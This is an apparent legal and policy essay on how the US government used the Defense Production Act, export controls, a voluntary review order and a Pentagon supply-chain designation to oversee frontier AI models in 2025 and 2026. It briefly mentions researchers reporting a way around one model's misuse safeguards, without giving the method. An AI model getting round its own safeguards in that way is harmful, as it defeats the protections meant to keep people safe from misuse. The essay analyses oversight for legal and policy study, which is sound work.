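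The Act's sunset clause is a defect, but it played no part in the order's revocation, because Trump revoked the order eight months before the Act lapsed. Such clauses are not typical of security laws. IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers act, has no expiry date, although a president must renew each emergency every year. A government can also keep rules in force after the statute behind them expires. When the old export control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents used IEEPA to maintain its rules until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018.

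An ordinary statute requiring frontier developers to report would have been much harder to remove, because Trump could not have revoked it himself. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2025, but their 53 Senate seats were seven short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. To repeal the statute, they would have needed Democratic votes or a budget bill, from which Senate rules exclude most provisions that are not about money.

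A statute can remain in force and still have little effect, however, as the Corporate Transparency Act shows. Congress passed it in January 2021, over Trump's veto of the defense bill that contained it, and required millions of companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted all domestic companies, so hardly anyone had to report. An AI statute that left the computing threshold to the secretary of commerce, as Biden's order did, would have been vulnerable to the same treatment. A secretary who disliked the law could have raised the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^28, which no company would have exceeded.

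Congress could have guarded against this by writing the threshold, the questions and the filing dates into the law and allowing few exemptions. An administration could still have declined to prosecute anyone, but federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, longer than a presidential term, so a company that stopped filing in 2025 would have risked prosecution under the next administration. Most large companies would probably have kept sending the reports, though it is less certain that anyone in the government would have read them.

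A statute would very likely have preserved the reporting duty, and perhaps a more limited version of the oversight. But Congress had not passed one by October 2023 and showed little sign of doing so. Biden was choosing between an order that his successor could cancel and no reporting duty at all. The order was the better option, since it produced at least one round of answers from developers.

The testing agreements had no legal force but outlasted the binding order because neither side needed a president's signature to continue them. They last only while both sides are content with them, and would be least dependable with a company that had something to hide.

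Revocation also left the underlying powers in place. A later president could quickly restore the reporting duty without asking Congress, provided that section 705 had not lapsed. Such powers can quickly come back into use. Less than 17 months after Trump cancelled Biden's order as too burdensome for AI companies, his own Commerce Department used export controls to make one of those companies withdraw its two best models.

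## Export controls as a power over who may use a model

The Commerce Department based its June 2026 order against Anthropic on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government decide what Americans may send or show to foreigners. The Act gives officials much more power than section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), because they can use it to forbid a transaction until the company obtains a licence. The Act also has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

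### What export law covers

The Act applies to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A jet engine is a good, its drawings are technology, and the program that controls it is software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations apply to almost everything in the United States and to American items anywhere in the world. Most of these items do not need an export licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, and an item's entry helps determine which destinations require a licence. Items subject to the regulations but not on the list are labelled "EAR99". Companies can usually export them freely unless the customer,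 the country or the intended use is a problem.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* gives "export" two meanings that matter for AI. The ordinary meaning is sending an item out of the country in any manner. The other, called a deemed export, is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of a protected group such as refugees. If an engineer in Boston shows a controlled chip design to a visiting German colleague, the law treats this as an export to Germany. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a national laboratory in California, lists reading plans, conversations and hands-on training among the ways such a release can happen.

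The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people cannot easily read. Letting a foreign engineer in California run a controlled program is therefore not a deemed export, as long as she does not see its source code or other controlled technology.

BIS can also require a licence by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, even for an item that would not otherwise need a licence. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government does not publish these letters.

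The regulations do not cover published software and technology. Material counts as published when its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on an open website. BIS still regulates some published encryption software and certain published files that a machine tool can use to make a gun.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

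President Joe Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The rule limited chip exports by country and added some model weights to the control list. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting order. It treated the weights as a valuable file that someone might copy or send abroad. It did not require a licence for a foreign customer to send questions to a model running on its developer's servers.

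The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement, while other lawyers treat the rule as already rescinded. Either way, the department was not enforcing any listing of model weights in June 2026.

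### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

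Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

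Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

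The order did not prohibit Americans in the United States from using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

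### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that the trouble began when another company reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic later said the report came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

An administration official told reporters that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and had sent the letter only when this failed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's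 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon report concerned a narrow weakness that gave access only to routine defensive work. The company found that many other models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

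Anthropic has the better evidence about the report itself. If much weaker models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that work from an attacker. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in its tests, but it named the models, which made its claim easier to check. The government's wider worry was reasonable, since a minor failure can mean that a more serious one is possible. In its account, Anthropic does not address the claim that it refused to pause, which makes it harder to judge whether the letter was a last resort.

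Lutnick's stated reason also does not quite match what officials told the press. He wrote about foreign military intelligence, while they talked mainly about weak safeguards and an uncooperative company. Export law lets the department control the spread of dangerous technology, but it does not give it a general power to discipline companies for bad judgment.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers rated the safeguards more highly than the order suggests.

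### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily after the order. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

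He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, in what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a "fragile truce".

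Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public.

### What the government would have to prove

On June 23, while the order was still in force, Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sued the US government in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company, which makes litigation software, had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both the export control statute and the 1977 emergency powers law, IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

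No court appears to have ruled on the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week after Legion sued, and judges usually dismiss a case about an order that has ended. Legion could argue that its case should continue because Lutnick expressly kept the power to impose the order again.

To defend the full order, the government would need to establish all of the following:

1. The two models are items subject to export regulations.
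2. A foreign person who uses a model on Anthropic's servers receives an export of it.
3. At least one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited applies to these models and to every foreign person.
4. The department can impose the requirement by a letter to one company.
5. The order does not violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

The government would probably win the argument that the regulations cover the models. The regulations apply to all items in the United States except those they exclude, and model weights are plausibly software, technology or both. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. They also object that Lutnick did not identify any other item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. That objection matters less if a model counts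 as software as well as technology.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the question travels to a server, the model computes an answer, and the server sends back text. The weights stay on the server, and the user never sees them, the source code, or the model's design.

Letting a foreign user query a chatbot does not look like sending the model abroad. If the user is inside the United States, the government must show a "release", which under 15 C.F.R. § 734.15 normally requires an inspection or exchange that reveals technology or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* relies heavily on this statement and concludes that calling a chatbot's answer a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

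BIS had also told companies in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to regulate remote use, though Congress sometimes passes a law merely to remove doubt.

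The government's case depends on what it says Anthropic exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities:

| What counts as the export | Who would need permission | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach them; data centers abroad | Does not affect ordinary users |
| Certain answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who receive them | Lutnick's letter did not name any type of answer |
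| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had treated remote use as outside export law |

A control on weights has the strongest legal basis. A foreign employee who can open the weights file has access to the technology itself. A company that runs a model in a data center abroad must first send the weights there, which is an export in the ordinary sense. So the government could probably defend part of the order even if it lost on the part covering chatbot users. Rozenshtein warns, however, that barring foreign employees would make it very hard for American AI companies to attract the foreign researchers they depend on.

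The theory about answers is more inventive. Because "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use another controlled item, an answer containing such information for a controlled hacking tool could itself be controlled technology. This avoids the difficulty over release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the theory would justify controls only on dangerous answers, while a ban on all use would also block a foreign student's questions about French grammar. To defend such a ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the parties disputed.

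The government's best argument that using a model can amount to exporting it is distillation, in which a foreign rival trains its own model on the answers it receives. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so it could hardly deny the danger. Harvard Law Review responds that people can also, with effort, work backwards from object code to source code, yet BIS does not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. Distillation also requires bulk use, so it is a better reason for limiting suspicious accounts than for banning someone who asks ten questions a week.

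The statute may give the government a little more room. Congress wrote that "export" *includes* sending an item abroad or releasing technology, which suggests that the list is not complete, whereas BIS's regulation defines "export" to *mean* the things on its list. BIS could try to broaden its regulation, but it must follow the existing one until it does. A court would probably also ask whether Congress had meant to give the Commerce Department so much power over software, and the major questions doctrine would make that harder for the government to show.

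The government would probably lose a challenge over ordinary hosted use, because the regulation, BIS's earlier advice and the way the technology works all favor the challengers.

### Whether the two provisions fit

Kessler testified that BIS does not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off on an is-informed letter as they would on a licence application. The Anthropic order did not go through interagency review, and he thought it did not need to.

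That is a good answer for the military intelligence rule, which lets BIS act by specific notice, but a much weaker one for the power over emerging technologies. Congress told the president to identify those technologies through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. The department's interim controls apply to "technology identified pursuant to" that process. The department can impose an interim control before writing a full regulation, but on a natural reading, the government must still identify the technology first.

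In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for public comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, so the government could reply that it had begun this work long before. But that request did not decide whether AI belonged on the list, and the department would also have to explain how such a broad category led to two products from one company. In a letter dated June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about the process, whether other models had the same abilities, and who had carried out the technical tests.

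The military intelligence rule avoids that problem, but it is aimed at particular countries, and Lutnick used it to cover every foreign person. The government's best defense is the risk of diversion. A ban on users in China alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis, though they call the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

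The diversion argument justifies suspicion of anonymous accounts in many countries, but it is much weaker for a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's headquarters whose identity the company already knows. The 2018 Act also states a policy of using export controls "only to the extent necessary", which makes it harder to defend a ban with no exceptions for known employees or allied governments.

The power over emerging technologies could support a worldwide control, but the government seems to have skipped a required step. The military intelligence rule did not require that step, but it is a poor basis for a worldwide control.

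### Control by private letter

The objection that one company should not face a private rule is stronger as policy than as law, because Congress evidently expected letters like this one. It told the secretary to set up ways of informing people of a licence requirement "either individually by specific notice" or by changing a regulation. The statute's section on emerging technologies also includes, as an example of an interim control, informing a person that a licence is required.

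The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from most of the federal law on administrative procedure, including the usual requirement of public comment and right to sue over an arbitrary decision. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute, but it has a harder case than it would against most agencies.

Letters let BIS act quickly when a company is about to ship a dangerous item. A public proposal followed by months of comments would come too late and might alert the buyer. BIS usually uses a letter to tell a chip company to stop selling a certain product to a certain customer. Lutnick's letter instead changed the terms on which the whole world could use two products, without naming any customer and with no public explanation of what other developers should do to avoid the same treatment.

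The Act states that the export control system should be transparent and predictable. A court might not enforce that general statement against a particular letter, but the statement is a good reason to replace an emergency letter with a public rule once the emergency has passed. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could define the abilities that concern it and place models with those abilities in a temporary category on the control list. That would give every developer the same notice.

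### Whether the order limited speech

A chatbot takes in and produces language, so a ban on using one affects speech in some sense. It is harder to say whose speech, since people don't read a model's weights to learn what its developer thinks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections.

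The closest precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights have a weaker claim to protection, since people cannot read them the way they read source code.

Users have a better claim, because Americans have a right to receive information as well as to speak, and many use chatbots for research and writing that the Constitution plainly protects. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, also requires a licensing system for speech to have safeguards, including a quick decision and prompt access to a court. Lutnick's order had no end date and did not provide for judicial review.

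The government would reply that it was controlling what the model can do, not what anyone says. On this view, a program that finds weaknesses in a bank's software is a tool, even though its output is text. The order mentioned no opinion or topic. The Supreme Court has also held that foreign organizations abroad have no First Amendment rights, so many of the users the order directly excluded could not bring this claim.

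This defense is strong for a narrow control on hacking assistance but weaker for an order that also covered essays, legal research and medical questions. Courts ask whether a rule restricts much more speech than its purpose requires, and the order restricted every use of the model by every foreign person, including students and workers living in the United States.

Legion also argued that Fable and its answers fall under IEEPA's exception for informational materials. Harvard Law Review says export regulations have no such limit, but this appears to be a mistake, because section 4813(b) of the 2018 Act bars officials from using the Act to control items that the IEEPA exception protects. The exception does not cover some exports controlled on security grounds, so it may help Legion less than it seems to.

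Anthropic might have had a separate claim that the order was retaliation. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in 2026, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the blacklisting was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. Her decision did not concern the export order, which came from another department and was supported by a specific security report. To win on the same ground, Anthropic would have to show that Commerce officials wanted to punish it, and the fairly quick settlement is some evidence that they did not.

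### A model with published weights

If a company posts a model's weights on a public website and lets anyone copy and share them, the published-software exclusion would normally apply. BIS could not then use an is-informed letter to stop foreigners from downloading the weights, however good the model was at hacking. A developer that keeps its weights private and filters every request can therefore face stricter control than one that gives its model away without filters.

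The exclusion for published weights has limits. Weights are still subject to the regulations until the company posts them, so a letter sent the day before release would raise a much harder question. A company that forbids users to pass the weights on may not qualify for the exclusion. BIS could also try to write a new exception to it, as it did for encryption software and gun files, though a rule against publishing would invite a more serious First Amendment challenge. None of this would help much after publication. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to work at other points.

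Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that reproduced Fable's results in Anthropic's tests. Export controls on Fable could not keep foreign users from a Chinese model. In the 2018 Act, Congress described controls imposed by one country as generally less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources.

The exclusion also creates a problem for the government's theory of hosted use. Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable might count as published, since BIS's examples of publication include subscriptions open to anyone. That argument seems to fail because subscribers get answers, not the model, unless the government treats answering a question as releasing the model. On that theory, Anthropic had already released Fable to the public before the letter arrived. The government could point out that Anthropic's terms restrict what users may do with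 the answers, but it would still have to explain why use counts as a release when the government needs to show an export and not when Anthropic claims the exclusion.

### A citizen using a model at home

When an American citizen in the United States uses Fable on a US server, there is no export under any of the government's theories, because the user is not a foreign person and nothing leaves the country. Export law therefore gives the Commerce Department no power to forbid that use. Such users still lost access on June 12 because Anthropic could not distinguish their accounts from those of foreigners.

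The government could say that Anthropic chose to shut the models down, and that it could have asked users for proof of citizenship or permanent residence instead. Anthropic might have done so with a few months' notice, but it had 90 minutes, and withdrawing the models was the only safe way to comply in that time. A power over foreign users can thus become a power over all users when a service does not know which of them are foreign. Companies could reduce this effect by checking passports, but Americans would then have to identify themselves to use a chatbot.

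Location matters as well as nationality. If the same citizen takes a laptop to Mexico, then under the government's broad theory the model's answers would count as exports to Mexico, and the order covered "any destination worldwide".

An American criminal in Ohio could use a flaw in Fable's safeguards to attack a local hospital. The order prevented this only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably, it could have obeyed the order in full and the criminal would still have had access.

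## When voluntary review works as a licence

Ten days before the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order set up a voluntary government review of some new AI models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. By August 2026, critics on the left and the right were calling the result a licensing system anyway.

### Telling a licence from an agreement

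A licence is permission that the law requires before someone may act. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and selling without approval is a crime. Either side can decline or leave a voluntary agreement and lose only the agreement's benefits. De facto licensing is a formally voluntary arrangement under which companies in practice wait for government approval.

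Four questions help to tell them apart:

- **Who may refuse?** Under a licence the government can refuse the company. Under an agreement the company can also refuse the government.
- **What does refusal cost?** If a company that says no risks losing its product, its right to say no is worth little.
- **Who sets the standard?** A company can prepare for a published test, but it can only guess at a private one.
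- **Who can appeal?** A formal refusal normally comes with reasons and a route to a court.

The consequences of refusing review matter most in deciding whether an arrangement is really a licence. A permit that officials grant on a whim is still a permit, so standards and appeals have more to do with whether the licence is fair.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump in September 2026. They promised internal controls, outside audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing these promises, which Trump called "morally binding". A company that broke them would risk embarrassment, but no official has to approve its next model.

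### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order followed Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on June 2, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

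The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security department's cyber agency 60 days to build a process with four parts:

1. **A benchmark.** Officials develop a classified way of measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. **A designation.** The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
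3. **Access.** The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who gets the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

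Thirty days is a maximum, and the order does not require a developer to wait for a verdict. Officials learn what a model can do and help choose its first users, but the order does not provide for them to decide whether the public may have it.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, calls the export order against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of this promise. Legally, the order probably didn't contradict section 3(c), because the clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. Section 3(c) did not promise developers that the government would leave their releases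 alone.

Trump could not have created a formal permit system through the order anyway. He cited no particular statute in it, and a commentary in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit requirement that lacked one. This legal weakness gives officials a reason to keep review informal, because a company can challenge a rule in court but has little to challenge once it has accepted a request.

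### The unpublished framework

Officials met the August 1 deadline for the framework. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using them. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported the same day that the White House had invited AI companies to review the document.

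Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that large companies had read the framework, while the government had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted it published. In October, Conner listed basic questions outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would matter a great deal to Britain, whose AI institute has tested American models before release since 2024. The administration was still withholding the framework in early November.

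Trump's order does not require this much secrecy. It classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which presumably covers matters such as how to apply, how long officials may keep a model and who handles complaints.

### The launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic and while Claude Fable 5 was still offline. It said it had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said it came "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. These accounts all come from the Center for American Progress article.

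No law required OpenAI to agree. But an export order had just taken Anthropic's flagship product off the market, and the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a similar letter. Even if OpenAI could have overturned that letter in court, it would have lost sales in the meantime.

What standard GPT-5.6 had to meet is unclear. The benchmark was not due until August, so officials were probably not using a finished version. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that had predicted a "de facto involuntary" licensing system when Trump signed the order, wrote on the day of the launch that nobody knew the requirements, including the administration. That is an outsider's view, but it fits the timing. OpenAI also had nothing to appeal, because a request is not a legal decision and the order creates no right that a company can enforce against the government.

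The request went further than the order. Under the order, the government gets access to a model before trusted partners do, and officials have no role in the later release to the public. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 on June 26, but the public had to wait.

| | New drug approval | 2024 testing agreements | September 2026 commitment | GPT-5.6 launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse? | The FDA | Either side | The companies | OpenAI, on paper |
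| Cost of a company's refusal | Criminal and civil penalties | Loss of the government's testing help | No stated penalty | Possibly an export order |
| Who sets the standard? | Congress and the FDA, in public | Nobody; the tests had no pass mark | The White House and the companies, in broad terms | Officials, in private |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal court | Nothing to appeal | Nothing to appeal | No clear route |

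OpenAI may have had innocent motives, such as sharing the government's worry about hacking or simply wanting to stay on good terms with a large customer. No threat to the company has become public, and its chief executive's complaints on social media don't suggest he was frightened. The Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, but this is an inference, though a very reasonable one.

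On balance, the licence label fits the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI was ready to release it, but waited at officials' request until they agreed. There is less evidence of a permanent licensing system. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writes that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of two leading models within weeks. But Anthropic's models came off the market under a legal order backed by penalties, so GPT-5.6 is the only clear case of a company waiting without such an order. Later launches would be better evidence, but the government does not publish which models it has reviewed or how long each one waited.

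The think tank also accuses the administration of pressuring other companies to join, though it does not name them or describe the pressure. The testing agreements the Commerce Department had announced by May 2026 did not include Meta or Nvidia, which both develop advanced models. Either could legally decline a review but would take the same risk as OpenAI, perhaps without an established relationship with the testers.

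A small developer cannot show that it meets a standard it has never seen. When a developer publishes its model's weights, the government loses most of its leverage, because export controls generally do not cover published weights. Officials therefore have a strong reason to step in before release, and the developer has a reason not to tell them what it plans to release.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

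Commerce officials worried that Anthropic's models were too widely available, but the Defense Department wanted fewer limits on its own use of them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

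On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

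Hegseth presumably had in mind Title I, the Act's power over priority orders. This probably would not have worked, because a priority order gets the government a product sooner, and Hegseth wanted the product on different terms. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. No court has decided whether a ban on certain uses counts as such a term.

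In 2024 the government used the DPA to ask developers how safe their models were. Hegseth later threatened to use it to remove limits that a developer had adopted partly for safety. The Act's definition of national defense is broad enough to support both purposes, and the Act does not require a president to put a model's safety ahead of its availability.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation of March 3 relied on two procurement statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41, which Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute separately, because cases under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals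 court in Washington.

In her August 27 ruling for Anthropic in California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and exceeded their authority under section 3252. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The day after the designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic's chief executive about their contract talks and said "we are very close here". Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor, as MeriTalk reported.

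On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. That section refers to "any person", while the similar section 3252 concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system. Anthropic argued that both were about hostile actors. The majority held that a supplier's motive does not matter and that to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable.

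On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's order blocks one designation, and the other remains in effect.

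The Pentagon has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, points to the uncertainty that commanders face when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A military can't plan around a tool if it may have to argue with the supplier about using it. But Hegseth himself told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, so the Pentagon could have solved the problem by buying from one of them, without branding Anthropic a security risk.

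Neither statute lets the Pentagon stop a company from releasing a model to the public, so the designation is not a licence. But it makes refusing the government riskier. A developer that receives a non-binding request from another part of the government now knows that the Pentagon designated a company that turned it down, and that an appeals court has so far let some of that action stand.

### Whether the arrangement is justified

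The first argument for informal review is speed. Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and officials finished the framework two months later. Congress could hardly have moved as fast. According to Duball, House speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the AI proposals of an earlier House task force. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them is dangerous from the day it is released, and a few weeks' head start lets a hospital or a power company repair its systems first. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the move against Mythos may have been legitimate.

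The need to act quickly is a much better defense of what happened in June than of what has happened since. The government had no settled process when Anthropic and OpenAI were ready to launch. It has had one since August, and an emergency does not explain why that process is still unpublished.

The government has strong reasons to classify the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold. A public benchmark could show attackers which systems are weak, and developers could train their models to score low on it. But an attacker would learn nothing useful from a rule that officials must answer within 30 days, or from the name of the office that hears complaints.

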